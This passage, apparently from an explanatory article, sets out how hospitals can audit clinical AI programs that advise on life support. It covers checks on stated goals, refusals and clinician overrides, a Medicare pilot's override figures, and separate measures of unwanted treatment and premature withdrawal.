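Standard data fields would help programs as well as doctors. The federal standard for exchanging health data now has a field for recording that a patient has a directive, but ONC added it in a later version than the one developers had to support by the end of 2025. Even with that field, a dosing program could not determine from "directive on file" that the patient has refused dialysis. A language model could read the scanned document, but someone would need to check its reading with the patient or surrogate, especially if the refusal depended on the chance of recovery.

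### An audit before use

Because so little is required of developers, hospitals have to ask most of the questions themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the disclosures ONC is abolishing into purchase contracts and require them again with every model update. A hospital worried about both unwanted treatment and premature withdrawal could add the following checks.

| Check | What the hospital should find out | Support for the check |
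|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | What score would the program give to death, recovery and survival in permanent unconsciousness? | **Evidence** that different goals produce different advice |
| Excluded patients | Did developers leave out patients whose treatment stopped, and do the results change if they are included? | **Evidence** from simulations that the choice can distort results |
| Survivors | Where were survivors living after six months or a year, and what could they do? | **Evidence** from trials that survival and function can diverge |
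| Refusals | Does the program show a refusal and stop recommending the refused treatment? | **Proposal**, although directives are known to be hard to find |
| Overrides | Can doctors easily reject the advice, and does anyone review why they did? | **Proposal**, with indirect evidence from Medicare |
| Monitoring | How often do patients get treatment they refused, and how often does treatment stop too soon? | **Proposal**, although accuracy checks alone can miss harm |

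Evidence shows that the first three checks look for real problems. No one appears to have tested whether hospitals that carry out this audit give better care.

A hospital can test how a program handles treatment refusals before using it with patients. Staff could create test records for two patients who are identical except that one has refused vasopressors. If the program recommends vasopressors for both, it has failed. Staff should also test a conditional refusal, such as accepting a ventilator for only a week, and a refusal the patient has since withdrawn.

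Records of how often clinicians override an AI can reveal problems that the vendor's own figures do not. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The pilot concerned payment rather than life support, but a hospital could also count how often its clinicians override an AI.

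Recording only the cases in which doctors reject a program's advice could discourage them from rejecting it. De Melo-Martín (2026) points out in *When Medical AI Works Well* that doctors who reject the advice may have to justify themselves, while those who follow it may not. If the patient then dies, rejecting the advice can look reckless. A hospital could reduce this pressure by reviewing a random sample of cases in which doctors followed the advice, and by accepting "the patient refused" as a complete reason for rejecting it.

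Unwanted treatment and premature withdrawal need separate measures, since a hospital could reduce one by increasing the other:

unwanted treatment = patients given a treatment they had refused / patients with a recorded refusal

early withdrawal = withdrawals before the recommended observation period / all withdrawals for a poor prognosis

Early withdrawal of treatment after a severe brain injury is only a warning sign. The recommended wait is at least 72 hours, but some earlier withdrawals will be right and some later ones will still be too soon. Counting unwanted treatment among patients with recorded refusals misses the refusals nobody recorded, so reviewers should also ask survivors and families whether the patient got the treatment they wanted. Small reviews can be falsely reassuring. By the rule of three, a hospital that finds no unwanted treatment among 100 patients with recorded refusals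 could still have a true rate of about 3%.
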